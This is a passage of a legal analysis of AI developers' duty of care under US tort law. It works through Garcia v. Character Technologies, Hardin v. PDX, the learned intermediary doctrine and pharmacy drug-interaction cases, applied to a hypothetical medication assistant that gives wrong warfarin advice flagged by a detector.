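*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), decided by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, is the best-known American ruling on a chatbot company's duty of care. Sewell Setzer, who was 14, spent months talking to Character.AI chatbots that played *Game of Thrones* characters. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, where the founders had developed an earlier chatbot.

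The defendants asked Judge Conway to dismiss the case before anyone had tested the evidence. At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they support a plausible claim. Conway allowed most of the claims to continue, including those for negligence, defective design and failure to warn.

The defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty because they had no special relationship with him. Garcia replied that the company's control over the chatbot was enough, but the judge noted that she cited no authority for this. The judge instead found a duty under Florida's rule that people whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others owe them a duty of care if they are in a position to control the risk. Releasing the app to the public met that test, so the judge did not have to find that the company had detected danger in any particular conversation.

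Judge Conway also held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. The clinic's patient would therefore do better to complain that the developer failed to block high-scoring answers than only that the answer was wrong. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, calls the distinction illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. The warfarin case partly supports this criticism, since a court would have to examine the answer to decide whether the system should have blocked it.

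The claims against Google are closer to the clinic case, because Google did not run the app. The judge allowed Garcia to argue that Google had supplied a component of the product. Under the rule she relied on, a component maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. Eric Goldman's blog warns that this could make any company that supplies a model strictly liable for whatever other firms build with it. The rule is narrower than that, because it does not cover a company that supplies a sound component and leaves the customer to build the product. However, a developer whose model gives dangerous drug advice may have trouble showing that the component was sound.

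Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting. Google cited its role as an investor and service provider in its defense, but the judge distinguished *Taamneh* because Google had allegedly tailored its cloud services to Character Technologies' needs. A developer is closer to Google's position if its engineers helped the clinic group build its medication assistant, and closer to that of the platforms in *Taamneh* if it sells the same interface to every customer.

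Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge, which the judge explained using bank fraud cases. Ignoring "red flags" such as unusual account activity does not show that a bank knew of a fraud. But in another case, a bank's own fraud investigator had allegedly examined the accounts and quickly concluded that something unusual was happening. A court found that this, along with entries in an internal report, supported a plausible claim of actual knowledge. An unread flag on the warfarin answer looks like the red flags that were not enough, while a flag that a pharmacist at the developer had read and confirmed looks more like the investigator's conclusion.

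The defendants' free speech argument shows another difficulty with the conduit comparison. They argued that users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words, but the judge was not prepared to hold at that stage that the words were speech. According to Eric Goldman's blog, they obviously were, and the proper question was who was speaking. The defendants avoided answering that question by relying on the rights of listeners. A company that claims the words as its own speech has a stronger First Amendment argument but can no longer easily say that it merely carried them.

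The ruling is one trial judge's view of unproven allegations, and other judges can follow its reasoning but do not have to. No appeal court reviewed it, and no jury heard the case. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle the case, along with four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. The terms were not immediately available. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause.

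### Hardin v. PDX

*Hardin v. PDX, Inc* (2014), a California Court of Appeal case, shows that a company can stop being a mere conduit without writing any content. Kathleen Hardin went blind and was left with severe, permanent scars after she began taking lamotrigine, a drug that can cause a dangerous skin reaction called Stevens-Johnson syndrome. Wolters Kluwer Health wrote the drug's information leaflet, and PDX supplied the software through which pharmacies obtained such leaflets. The Safeway store that sold Hardin the drug printed a leaflet and gave it to her.

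One of the full leaflet's eight sections warned in capital letters of serious and sometimes fatal rashes. PDX's software had once let pharmacies print a five-section version that left this warning out, but PDX removed the option in 2005 in response to regulatory guidelines. Safeway wanted the option back. PDX reprogrammed the software for Safeway, but first obtained a release from liability and an indemnity, a promise to cover PDX's losses if someone sued. Their 2006 agreement acknowledged that the full version would better help patients use their medication properly and avoid harm.

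Hardin received the short leaflet. She said that it was her only information about the drug, that she relied on it, and that she would not have taken the drug if the leaflet had included the warning about rashes.

PDX described itself as a "pass through" business that never modified the text of a leaflet. It asked the court to strike out Hardin's claims under California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets defendants end weak lawsuits over protected speech early. Wolters Kluwer had already used this law to get out of the case, because the trial court found that its leaflets were protected speech and that Hardin could not show Wolters Kluwer owed her a duty. The trial court refused PDX's request, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision.

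The appeal court reasoned that PDX might have assumed a duty to patients by providing a service that it should have recognised was necessary to protect them. There was evidence that PDX knew the short leaflets could put patients at risk. The leaflet told patients that it was incomplete and that they should consult their doctors, but the court held that this affected only whether PDX had taken enough care, not whether it owed a duty. Section 230 did not help PDX either, because Hardin was suing over PDX's deliberate change to its software, which let Safeway hand out leaflets without the warnings, rather than over access to another company's leaflet. The court also allowed her to argue that the software itself, rather than the information, was a defective product.

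The ruling came at an early stage, when Hardin had to show only "minimal merit". The court accepted her evidence as true and did not weigh it against PDX's. It did not decide that PDX had been careless or had caused her injuries. Eric Goldman's blog argues that the facts looked like a standard Section 230 case, and warns that plaintiffs could avoid the law by claiming that a website should have programmed its software differently. But it acknowledges that cutting the warnings may have turned an accurate leaflet into an incomplete one, much like deleting the word "not".

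Wolters Kluwer, which wrote the leaflet and included the warning, left the case. PDX, which distributed the leaflet and had made the change that kept the warning from Hardin, had to stay. A court comparing an AI developer with a conduit should therefore ask who controlled which warnings reached the patient, as well as who wrote the text.

*Hardin* would closely match the clinic case if the developer had originally blocked high-scoring answers, then switched the block off at the clinic group's request in return for an indemnity. In the example, the developer never blocked anything, so it did not remove a protection patients already had. *Hardin* therefore helps the patient less, although the developer also cannot say it was following its customer's wishes. In either version, an indemnity would let the developer recover its losses from the clinic group, but it would not stop the patient from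 suing the developer.

### What detection adds

Changing one fact at a time shows how much of the developer's responsibility comes from detection. In each version below, the patient receives the same wrong advice about warfarin.

| System | Writes the advice | Detects the danger | What happens | Likely starting point in US law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone line | No | No | A nurse gives the advice by phone | The telephone company owes no duty over the advice |
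| Mail service with a filter | No | Yes | A nurse emails the advice, and the filter stores a flag | Usually no duty, unless the service took on the task of protecting patients, altered the message or had a duty under a statute |
| Text generator without a detector | Yes | No | A model writes the advice, and nothing scores it | The developer owes ordinary care over the risks its model creates |
| Model with a detector | Yes | Yes | A model writes the advice, and a detector scores it at 0.92 | The developer owes the same duty, and the patient has better evidence that it breached the duty |

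Adding a filter to the mail service changes its responsibility little. The service did not create the danger, and *Cox* suggests that even many specific warnings will not make a conduit responsible for what its customers do. In passages reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy, the Court remarked that legislatures that wanted communication companies to remove content have apparently passed statutes to require it. Detection matters when the company has also done something else, such as changing the content, as PDX did, or promising protection, as a pharmacy might by advertising software that catches dangerous drug combinations.

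This result can seem harsh. If the filter were almost always right and a one-line alert would save a patient from a serious bleed, many people would say the mail service ought to send it. That is a good reason for a legislature to consider a duty to warn. But a judge who based such a duty on detection alone would also have to explain why it did not apply to every spam filter and virus scanner.

Adding a detector to the text generator changes much more. Without a detector, the developer can retrain the model, refuse whole categories of questions or attach a caution to every answer. Each of these measures also affects the harmless answers, which make up almost all of the million the model writes each month. With the detector, the developer can attach a caution only to the flagged answers, about one in 193, and still reach 180 of the 200 dangerous ones. A line telling the patient to ask a pharmacist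 before taking the drug would be a small burden at that rate, even though most of the flags are wrong.

The detector also gives the developer a second chance to prevent harm after the output is delivered. If someone at the developer had read the flag the next morning, the clinic group could have phoned the patient three days before she went to hospital. A developer without a detector would have had no reason to pick that conversation out of a million others.

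### Whether detection matters only to breach

A developer can accept this comparison and still object that its duty doesn't depend on detection. A restaurant owes its customers safe food whether or not the kitchen has a thermometer. The thermometer only makes it easier to prove that the staff ignored undercooked chicken. Similarly, the developer has a duty because its model wrote the answer, whether or not it has a detector.

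The objection matters in practice because judges generally decide whether a duty exists, while juries generally decide whether the defendant breached it. If the duty comes from writing the output, a developer without a detector cannot get the case dismissed by arguing that it saw nothing, and a patient cannot establish the duty by pointing to a stored flag.

Ramakrishnan's proposal would make detection even less important by bringing a version of product liability's malfunction doctrine into negligence. Under that doctrine, a driver whose new car loses its brakes on an ordinary journey can ask a jury to infer a defect without identifying the part that failed. Ramakrishnan would let a plaintiff reach the jury without further evidence of breach if the model behaves much as a person does when committing an intentional tort or a crime, or if it "clearly contravenes legitimate expectations of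 safe performance".

The clinic's patient has a good argument under the part about safe performance. People who use a medication assistant can reasonably expect it to know about a common and dangerous drug combination. The wrong answer would then be enough to take her case to a jury, whether or not it was flagged. Ramakrishnan also wants courts to extend the duty of care to some economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves like a serious human wrongdoer. Both proposals focus on the model's behavior rather than on what its developer noticed.

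These are proposals for changing the law, so the patient could not rely on them today. Even if they were adopted, the detector's records would still be important evidence, because she could reach a jury and lose. The developer could tell the jury that it had tested the model thoroughly and that 200 dangerous answers in a million is a low rate. The patient would then want to show that the developer's own system had marked this answer as dangerous and that the developer had arranged for no action to follow. The malfunction rule would help her less if the answer had been dangerous only because of her ulcer, since nobody could expect the model to allow for a medical record it never received.

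The best reply to the objection is that authorship does not settle what a duty requires. If the clinic group had instead downloaded a model and run it on its own computers, that model could have written the same sentence. Its developer could have trained it better or published clearer warnings, but could not have known about this answer or stopped it. The clinic developer could have detected the answer and stopped it. This difference matters under the Florida test in *Garcia*, which includes whether the defendant was in a position to control the risk as well as whether it created one.

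As a developer might point out, training already gives it enough control to satisfy the Florida test, so the duty exists before anyone installs a detector. But what reasonable care requires after the model has written an answer depends on what the developer can still see and do. A developer that can recognise and stop a dangerous answer has more to do than one that cannot, whether a court treats this as the scope of the duty or as part of breach.

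Authorship is also a poor guide to dividing responsibility between the two companies. Suppose the developer had sent the score of 0.92 to the clinic group's software, and the group had ignored it. The same model would have written the same answer, but the clinic group would deserve more of the blame, because its share depends on what it could see and understand.

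## Decide whether the deployer can judge the risk

For 60 years, American courts have considered when a company that knows of a danger in a prescription drug may rely on someone else to protect the patient. Whether an AI developer can leave a danger to its deployer is a similar question. The courts' main answer is the learned intermediary rule, which lets a drug maker meet its duty to warn by adequately warning the prescribing doctor instead of the patient. The AI developer in the clinic case would like to treat the clinic group the same way, as an expert customer that looks after its own patients.

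### Where the learned intermediary rule comes from

The phrase comes from *Sterling Drug, Inc. v. Cornish* (1966), an Eighth Circuit case that the drug maker lost. Maxine Cornish took Aralen, a brand of chloroquine, every day for about four years. The drug destroys cells in the retina in a small percentage of patients, and she permanently lost part of her sight. A medical journal first described the condition in October 1959, almost a year after she started. Sterling Drug added the risk in 1960 to the product cards that its sales representatives gave to doctors, but it did not write to all doctors until January 1963, a month after she stopped taking the drug.

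Sterling argued that it had no duty to warn about such a rare reaction. Earlier courts had accepted this argument for goods sold over the counter, partly because a shopper who doesn't know about her own sensitivity cannot use a warning on the packet. The Eighth Circuit thought prescription drugs were different because a doctor who knows the early symptoms can watch for them, so a warning has an excellent chance of preventing the injury. The doctor's expertise was therefore a reason to require a warning. Sterling also blamed Cornish's doctors for not keeping up with the medical literature. The court replied that if the company had failed to make reasonable efforts to warn them, it was liable "regardless of anything the doctors may or may not have done".

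Later courts turned the idea into a defence for companies that do warn the doctor. The Arkansas Supreme Court's *Kowalski v. Rose Drugs of Dardanelle, Inc* (2011) repeats the usual reasons: the doctor independently decides that the drug suits the patient, the maker often has no practical way to reach each patient, and a direct warning could interfere with the doctor-patient relationship. A New Jersey decision quoted in FindLaw's *The Intersection of Madison Avenue and the Learned Intermediary Doctrine* adds that the doctor, who knows both the drug and the patient, can give "a highly individualized warning".

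These reasons apply unevenly to the clinic case. The developer can easily reach each patient because its model is already writing to her. Telling her to ask a pharmacist would hardly damage her relationship with her doctor. No doctor made an independent decision about the warfarin answer.

Under section 6(d) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, the American Law Institute's 1998 summary of the law, a maker of prescription drugs or medical devices must give reasonable warnings to the health-care providers who are in a position to reduce the risk. It must warn the patient directly if it knows, or has reason to know, that no provider will be in that position. The section does not cover language models as such, but it is useful to ask whether any given deployer is in a position to reduce the risk. A doctor who never sees the model's answer is not in that position, even if she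 has a medical licence.

### When a maker has to warn the patient directly

Courts have made exceptions to the rule where doctors play little or no role. In the Ninth Circuit's *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc.* (1968), Davis took a polio vaccine at a mass immunization clinic and contracted polio. The court held that the manufacturer had to make sure a warning reached the people taking the vaccine, because no doctor weighed the risk for each of them. In 1994, Nevada's Supreme Court also refused to apply the rule to mass immunization, according to Snell & Wilmer's *The Learned Intermediary Defense Advances in Nevada*.

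States disagree about whether the ordinary rule should apply to contraceptives. The highest court in Massachusetts held in 1985 that the makers of birth control pills must warn users directly, partly because a woman often chooses the pill herself and may see her doctor only once a year. Arkansas applied the ordinary rule. In a 1999 case about the contraceptive implant Norplant, New Jersey's Supreme Court made a further exception for drugs that makers advertise directly to patients. Few other states have followed it, but a company that has persuaded patients to ask for a drug has a weak argument that only the doctor's judgment matters.

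The clinic's medication assistant most resembles the mass immunization clinic. The assistant answers any patient who asks. The clinic group employs doctors, but none of them reviews an answer before the patient reads it.

### Sophisticated buyers

A related rule covers suppliers outside medicine. In the California Supreme Court's *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc* (2016), the supplier was a broker, Special Electric. It arranged the sale of raw asbestos from a South African mine to Johns-Manville, which put the asbestos into pipes (La Fetra, 2016, *California adopts sophisticated intermediary doctrine*). William Webb handled the pipes at work and developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. A jury awarded him $900,000 against Special Electric, although the company had never possessed the asbestos.

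Lewis Brisbois' *Daily Blast May 24, 2016* (2016) sets out the two-part test the court adopted. First, the supplier must either warn the buyer adequately or sell to a sophisticated buyer that it knows is, or should be, aware of the specific danger. Second, the supplier must reasonably rely on the buyer to warn the people who will use the product. Special Electric lost even though its buyer, Johns-Manville, was one of the largest asbestos companies in the world. According to HarrisMartin's *Calif. Supreme Court Adopts Sophisticated Intermediary Doctrine*, Special Electric had not shown that the company "actually and reasonably" relied on Johns-Manville to warn people like Webb.

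Under this test, the AI developer would first have to identify the specific danger that the clinic group knew about; pointing out that the group is a large medical business would not be enough. Any clinic should know that language models make mistakes about drugs, so the developer might not need to repeat that. But the clinic group could not know that this answer had scored 0.92. The developer would also need evidence that it relied on the group to protect patients, such as a contract term requiring a pharmacist to check each answer. If the developer knew that the assistant sent answers straight to patients, a court might well find that reliance unreasonable.

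### Four conditions for relying on the deployer

The drug and asbestos cases suggest that a developer can reasonably leave a risk to the deployer if the deployer has the expertise to understand it, receives the necessary information, knows the individual case and makes a real decision before anyone is hurt. The table applies these four conditions to four businesses that might use the same model.

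| Deployer | Has the expertise | Has the information | Knows the individual case | Decides on each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital whose doctors check AI drafts before sending them | Yes | For obvious errors, yes; for subtle ones, perhaps only with the developer's score | Yes | Yes, if they have time to read |
| Law firm whose lawyers file AI-drafted briefs | Yes | Yes, from legal databases | Yes | Yes |
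| Clinic group with the medication assistant | Yes | It never receives the score, but could run other checks | It holds the medical record, but the model never receives it | No |
| Hardware shop with a chatbot | Rarely | No | No | No |

At the hospital, a doctor's expertise can sometimes replace the developer's signal. A doctor who read a draft saying that warfarin and ibuprofen are safe together would recognise the mistake without seeing a score. Deployers depend more on the developer's information when errors are subtler. The doctor might not recognise a slightly wrong dose of a drug she seldom prescribes, but she could use a score to decide which of the day's drafts to check.

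A law firm is the clearest case for leaving responsibility with the deployer. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) discusses *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing six court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge sanctioned the lawyers, who had also tried to conceal how they wrote the brief. A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports it. The lawyer can look up each case in a legal database, so the developer doesn't need to flag invented citations, though doing so would save time.

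Restrepo and colleagues also argue that a model can write a long run of accurate text and then suddenly begin to invent cases, which would make spot checks unsafe. They derive this from a simplified model with a single attention head (one of the many components that weigh earlier words when a language model chooses the next one). This doesn't establish how often commercial systems fail this way, but checking every citation is sound advice regardless. The situation is different if the same firm puts a chatbot on its website to tell clients about filing deadlines. The firm still has the expertise to catch a wrong date, but no lawyer checks the chatbot's answer before a client relies on it.

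The hardware shop is at the other extreme. Suppose a customer asks its chatbot whether she can pour bleach down a drain after using an acidic drain cleaner, and the chatbot says yes. The mixture releases chlorine gas. The owner wanted a chatbot to answer questions about stock, has no training in chemistry and does not read the conversations, so the developer cannot reasonably expect the owner to catch this answer. However, a deployer that cannot judge a chatbot's answers on a subject can often still judge whether the chatbot should cover that subject. The owner could have limited this one to stock and opening hours.

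The clinic group is in between. The developer will object that the group employs people who would have recognised the mistake, but chose a design in which none of them would see it. This is a good argument that the group was careless, but it does little to show that the developer was careful, since a doctor who never sees an answer can't act as an intermediary.

### Pharmacies that held the warning

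The learned intermediary rule works best when the doctor knows more than anyone else about the patient's risk. But a pharmacy sometimes has information the doctor missed, because its computer stores the patient's allergies and other prescriptions and can raise an alert about that patient. These cases are the closest parallel in older law to an AI developer's detector flagging harmful output.

*Baker v. Arbor Drugs* is the most similar to the clinic case. Baker took Parnate, an antidepressant that is dangerous to combine with some other drugs. In February 1992, a doctor prescribed him the decongestant Tavist-D for a cold. Baker took the prescription to the Arbor Drugs store that had supplied his Parnate 11 days earlier. The store's computer system, Arbortech Plus, detected the interaction and printed the letter "I" beside the price on the label. The pharmacist said she never saw the alert,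 probably because a technician had overridden it, and that she would not have filled the prescription if she had known about the Parnate. Baker took both drugs and had a stroke that evening.

The trial court ruled that the pharmacy owed Baker no duty and that any liability lay with the doctor. The Michigan Court of Appeals reversed that ruling in *Baker v. Arbor Drugs, Inc* (1996). Earlier Michigan cases had generally protected pharmacists who filled prescriptions correctly, but none had addressed a pharmacist who filled two incompatible ones. The court held that Arbor Drugs had assumed a duty to use Arbortech Plus with due care, because it had put the system into use and advertised that it would detect harmful interactions. The court therefore did not need to create a general duty.

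In one commercial, the company warned that Coumadin, a brand of warfarin, could be very dangerous with a diabetes drug, and promised that Arbortech Plus would keep the pharmacist "aware of any possible medication interactions". The court also revived claims for fraud and for breach of Michigan's consumer protection law. A supervisor had testified that the system was new, incomplete and still being tested, so a jury could find that the company had advertised it recklessly. Baker's wife said that the couple used only that store for prescriptions and that she liked having their records on a computer.

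The Illinois Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc.* (2002) without relying on advertising. Heidi Happel had told her local Wal-Mart pharmacy on about six visits that she was allergic to aspirin and ibuprofen. Her doctor also knew about the allergies, but he did not know that people who have them should not take Toradol, the painkiller he prescribed. The pharmacy knew both facts. According to its manager, the pharmacist must have overridden the computer to fill the prescription. Happel took one dose and went into anaphylactic shock.

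Wal-Mart argued that the learned intermediary rule left all warnings to the doctor. The court replied that the reasons for the rule did not apply. The pharmacy only had to pass on information it already had, to either the doctor or the patient, and one telephone call would have been enough. It did not have to investigate the patient's condition or second-guess a medical judgment. The court limited the duty to cases where a pharmacy has information about a patient's allergies and knows the drug is contraindicated for that patient.

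Wal-Mart also warned that the ruling would discourage pharmacies from asking about allergies at all. The court was not persuaded. It reasoned that customers who answer such questions expect the pharmacy to act on the answers, and that a system that collected the information without any duty to use it left them at serious risk.

Nine years later, the Nevada Supreme Court's *Klasch v. Walgreen Co* (2011) adopted the learned intermediary rule for pharmacies and limited it in the same decision. A pharmacist in Nevada has no duty to warn about a drug's general risks, but one who knows of a risk specific to the customer must use reasonable care to warn the customer or notify the doctor. Helen Klasch had a suspected allergy to sulfa drugs, and Walgreens' computer flagged her prescription for one. An employee telephoned her, and a pharmacist overrode the flag after she reportedly said that she had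 taken the drug before without trouble. Klasch died of the same kind of skin reaction that had injured the patient in *Hardin v. PDX*.

Walgreens did much more than Arbor Drugs, since someone read the flag and contacted the customer. The court still sent the case back because it needed more evidence to decide whether the call was an adequate warning or whether a better one would have saved her. Her doctor had known about the possible allergy and prescribed the drug anyway. *Baker* and *Happel* also left open whether the pharmacy had breached its duty.

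### Courts that left the duty with the doctor

*Kowalski* reached the opposite result in the same year as *Klasch*. Kevin Curry died of mixed drug intoxication combined with alcohol, days after a doctor prescribed him several drugs, including methadone, Valium and Percocet. The Arkansas Supreme Court held that the pharmacy had no general duty to warn Curry, refuse the prescriptions or question the doctor. The court agreed with other courts that feared that pharmacists' warnings would make patients doubt decisions their doctors had already weighed.

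Two justices dissented. Chief Justice Hannah cited expert testimony that the store's software would have produced multiple interaction warnings for the prescriptions. Those warnings suggested that the doctor might have made a mistake, and checking would not have interfered with his judgment. Justice Brown accused the majority of requiring pharmacists to act as "robots". The majority said it had not decided that a pharmacist never owes a duty to warn, and that the evidence in this case did not support a special duty. There was also some evidence that the pharmacy had discussed the drugs with Curry.

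A later case in the Illinois Appellate Court shows how narrow the duty in *Happel* is. Stephan Urbaniak took Reglan, a stomach drug, for about six years and developed severe, incurable movement disorders. For most of that time, the drug carried the US Food and Drug Administration's strongest type of warning, which advised against treatment longer than 12 weeks in all but rare cases. His doctor did not know about the risk. The pharmacy gave Urbaniak a written guide containing the warning, but he did not read it. He argued that the pharmacy should have told him or his doctor about the warning in person. The court disagreed because the warning applied to patients in general, doctors often prescribed the drug for longer, and the pharmacy knew nothing about Urbaniak that made it especially dangerous for him.

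Happel and Urbaniak both had doctors who were unaware of an important risk. Happel won because the pharmacy could connect the risk to her, and Urbaniak lost because his pharmacy could only have repeated a general warning. *Kowalski* is harder to reconcile with these cases, since a combination of drugs one person is taking looks like a risk specific to that person. In states that follow *Kowalski*, a stored alert may not be enough to create a duty.

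The risk in the warfarin answer is specific, because the patient named both drugs and the detector scored the answer to her question. A published notice that the model sometimes makes mistakes about drugs would be more like the Reglan warning.

### When the developer is in the pharmacy's position

These cases pose a problem for the argument that detection should move responsibility from the deployer to the developer. The courts that imposed a duty placed it on the business that had the specific warning, which was also the one nearest the customer, rather than on the drug maker. The clinic group's place in the supply chain resembles the pharmacy's, and the AI developer's resembles the drug maker's.

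But the pharmacies' duty depended on what they knew or had promised, as well as on their position. Wal-Mart's general knowledge about Toradol would not have created a duty without Happel's allergy record. In the clinic case, the developer's system had the patient's question, the model's answer and the score of 0.92, while the clinic group's software received only the question and the answer. The developer is therefore more like Wal-Mart than like the company that made Toradol, since a drug maker normally knows nothing about the person taking the drug.

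One objection to this comparison is that the pharmacies' information was more reliable. Toradol was contraindicated for Happel according to established medical knowledge, whereas only about 3.5 per cent of the developer's flags are right. The Nevada Supreme Court quoted a federal appeal court's view that a pharmacy must warn about dangers it knows of "without investigation". The developer ran its check without being asked, but it would have to investigate further to find out which flags were right. *Happel* therefore supports a duty much more strongly after a pharmacist at the developer has confirmed a flag than when the developer has only the score.

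The other objection is that the clinic group could have found the danger itself. In 1992, Arbor Drugs had software that checked for drug interactions. A medical business in 2026 could run such software on its patients' questions, and a check for warfarin and ibuprofen would be among the most basic. The developer's score was the only warning in the example because the clinic group had not arranged another. This weakens the claim that responsibility should shift, at least for well-known drug interactions. The claim is stronger for errors that no ordinary tool can catch, such as an answer that misreads a patient's description of her symptoms.

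The burden of acting also depends on what the developer would have to do. The pharmacist in *Happel* had contacted doctors about allergies once or twice a month. If the developer's flags are spread evenly across its customers, the clinic group's patients account for about 518 flags a month, of which about 18 are correct. Calling 518 patients would be a serious burden, and most of the calls would cause needless alarm. Adding the score to the data that already goes to the clinic group's software would be a very small burden. Under *Happel*, the pharmacy could warn either the patient or the doctor, and by analogy a developer might meet its duty by warning the clinic group.

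If the developer sent the score, the clinic group would have a specific warning about its own patient, as Arbor Drugs did, and would have to use reasonable care in responding to it. It could combine the score with the record of her ulcer. But it would also receive many false alarms, and clinicians often override alerts even from systems they know well.

The patient has a separate argument under *Baker*, which depends less on how reliable the flag was. Nobody at Arbor Drugs with the expertise to judge the alert appears to have seen it, but the pharmacy had assumed a duty to use the system carefully. An AI developer that advertised that it screens medical answers for dangerous advice could face the same argument. The developer would be in a worse position than Arbor Drugs in one respect, because it had set up the system to store flags and do nothing else. It might accurately claim that the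 system "detects" dangerous answers, but would have difficulty defending a claim that the system "protects patients".

The patient, however, never saw the developer's advertising. Baker was a customer of the company that made the promise, and there was evidence that he relied on it. She would have to argue that the clinic group relied on the developer's promise on her behalf, perhaps by deciding not to buy an interaction checker. *Hardin* gives her some support, because the court accepted that a software supplier might have assumed a duty to patients it never dealt with. If the developer ran its detector without telling anyone, her argument from *Baker* would be much weaker.

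### A software company that left the diagnosis to a clinic

The Alabama Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* is closer to the AI supply chain because the company further from the patient supplied software. HeartWise licensed a heart-screening program to clinics. A clinic ran up to 31 tests on a patient and sent the data to HeartWise, whose software marked each result as normal or abnormal and returned a report.

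Josh Sampson, 29, went to one of these clinics after his father died of a congenital heart defect. The report marked his heart ultrasound as normal, and a nurse practitioner reportedly told him he was healthy. He died 17 days later of a different congenital heart condition. The court upheld the dismissal of his widow's negligence claim against HeartWise but allowed her fraud claim to continue, because it found substantial evidence that Sampson had relied on HeartWise's statements about its program. In its brochure, HeartWise had promised to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis".

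Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* attributes the negligence ruling to the licence, which left the clinic with final responsibility for interpreting scans and making diagnoses. An AI developer could cite the case if its own contract required the clinic group to check all medical advice. The case is a good comparison for a hospital where doctors read the drafts, but a weaker one for the medication assistant. HeartWise sent its results to a clinic, where a doctor reviewed them before the patient's follow-up visit, whereas the medication assistant's developer kept its score and the answer went straight to the patient. As in *Baker*, the company's advertising created a risk of liability, and its allocation of medical responsibility did not remove that risk.

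### Warning the institution as well as the doctor

A deployer is often an institution, such as a hospital, that makes decisions no single employee makes. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court considered whether a manufacturer that had warned the doctor also had to warn the hospital. Intuitive Surgical made the da Vinci robot, which surgeons use to operate through small incisions. Harrison Medical Center bought one and allowed surgeons to use it without supervision after two supervised operations.

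Scott Bildsten had completed two supervised operations with a surgical robot when he used it to remove Fred Taylor's prostate. The maker had advised surgeons not to use the robot on patients who were obese or had had lower abdominal surgery, and to tilt the patient steeply head down. Taylor was severely obese and had had three such surgeries, and Bildsten did not use the steep tilt because of Taylor's weight. Taylor's rectal wall tore during the operation. He never fully recovered and died about four years later.

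A jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning Bildsten. The Washington Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jury that Intuitive also owed a duty to warn the hospital. The state's product liability statute requires makers to provide warnings "with the product", and the hospital was the buyer. The hospital also needed the information to decide how much training to require before a surgeon could operate unsupervised. The court compared the hospital to an airline, which needs the aircraft's manual as much as its pilots do.

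According to the law firm Schwabe, the court held that the learned intermediary rule does not apply to a manufacturer's duty to warn the hospital. A manufacturer therefore cannot satisfy that duty by warning the surgeon. Bennett Bigelow & Leedom's *Dangerous Medical Device Manufacturers Owe Legal Duty to Warn Hospital* reports that strict liability, rather than negligence, governs whether the warning to the hospital was adequate.

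Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers' Duty to Warn*, calls the ruling a "significant and unwarranted expansion" of the state's law. Washington's hospital association had also supported the maker, arguing that a hospital is not in the best position to choose a patient's procedure. That is true, but the court wanted hospitals to have the maker's warnings when deciding who could use the machine, not when choosing procedures.

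The clinic group made similar decisions when it chose to offer drug advice and to send it without review. It needed to know how often the model made mistakes about drugs, and that the developer's system flagged some answers but delivered them anyway. Telling one of the group's doctors, or the programmer who connected the software, might not have been enough. *Taylor* concerned only general warnings that came with a machine, under one state's statute. It did not require the maker to watch each operation and alert the hospital when something looked wrong.

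### Proposals to extend the rule to medical AI

Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025) argues that the learned intermediary rule should apply when doctors use AI to make decisions, and perhaps also when AI replaces the doctor. Drug makers would then meet their duty to warn by giving warnings to the AI system, possibly in a machine-readable format. The firm reasons that the rule depends on doctors having more knowledge of drugs than patients do, and that AI may have even more. It also suggests that the defence becomes stronger when a doctor and an AI system make the same recommendation.

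But knowledge is only one of the four conditions. A doctor also owes the patient a duty, and the patient can sue a doctor who fails to act on a warning. If a model took the doctor's place, the drug maker would still have its defence, but the patient would have to sue the developer or deployer, whose duties are much less settled. The clinic's patient could end up with no clear claim against anyone. Agreement between a doctor and a model is also weak evidence if the doctor read the model's recommendation first.

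A different proposal would treat the AI developer as the maker and the doctor as the intermediary. The RISE Act, a bill in the US Congress, would apply this idea to several professions. Hogan Lovells advises companies to make clear in marketing and training that their tools support medical decisions and do not replace them. That description fits a hospital where a doctor reviews each draft with the patient's record open, but not the medication assistant, because nobody there makes a decision for the tool to support.

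Even where a doctor does decide, her information may go out of date. Holland & Knight's *Digital Health Liability Law in Flux* (2026) says product liability lawyers are debating how the rule applies to software that changes over time. A doctor can learn the risks of warfarin once and use that knowledge for years. But a model that handled warfarin correctly in March may get it wrong after an update in April, and the doctor will not know to check unless the developer tells her.

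## Decide what the developer had to warn about, and whom

When a developer doesn't disclose a risk, such as errors that an update introduced, the usual legal claim is failure to warn. The clinic's patient could claim that the developer never told the clinic group how often its model got drugs wrong, or that it never told anyone that her own answer had scored 0.92. Courts often hear the first kind of claim but have little experience with the second.

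### What the claimant has to prove

The details vary between states, and between negligence and strict liability, but a claimant generally has to prove that:

- the company knew of the risk or could have known of it
- the risk was not obvious to the people who needed the warning
- the company did not disclose the risk adequately
- an adequate warning would have prevented the injury.

Knowing about a hazard does not require being certain of it. In *T.H. v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corporation* (2017), a case about a drug given to pregnant women, the Supreme Court of California described a drug maker's duty to warn as covering "known or reasonably knowable" adverse effects. Federal rules also required the maker to update its label once there was reasonable evidence linking the drug to a serious hazard, even without proof that the drug caused it. Those rules do not bind AI developers, but a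 developer would be asking for more leniency than a drug maker gets if it claimed it could not warn about drug errors until it knew which of its flags were right.

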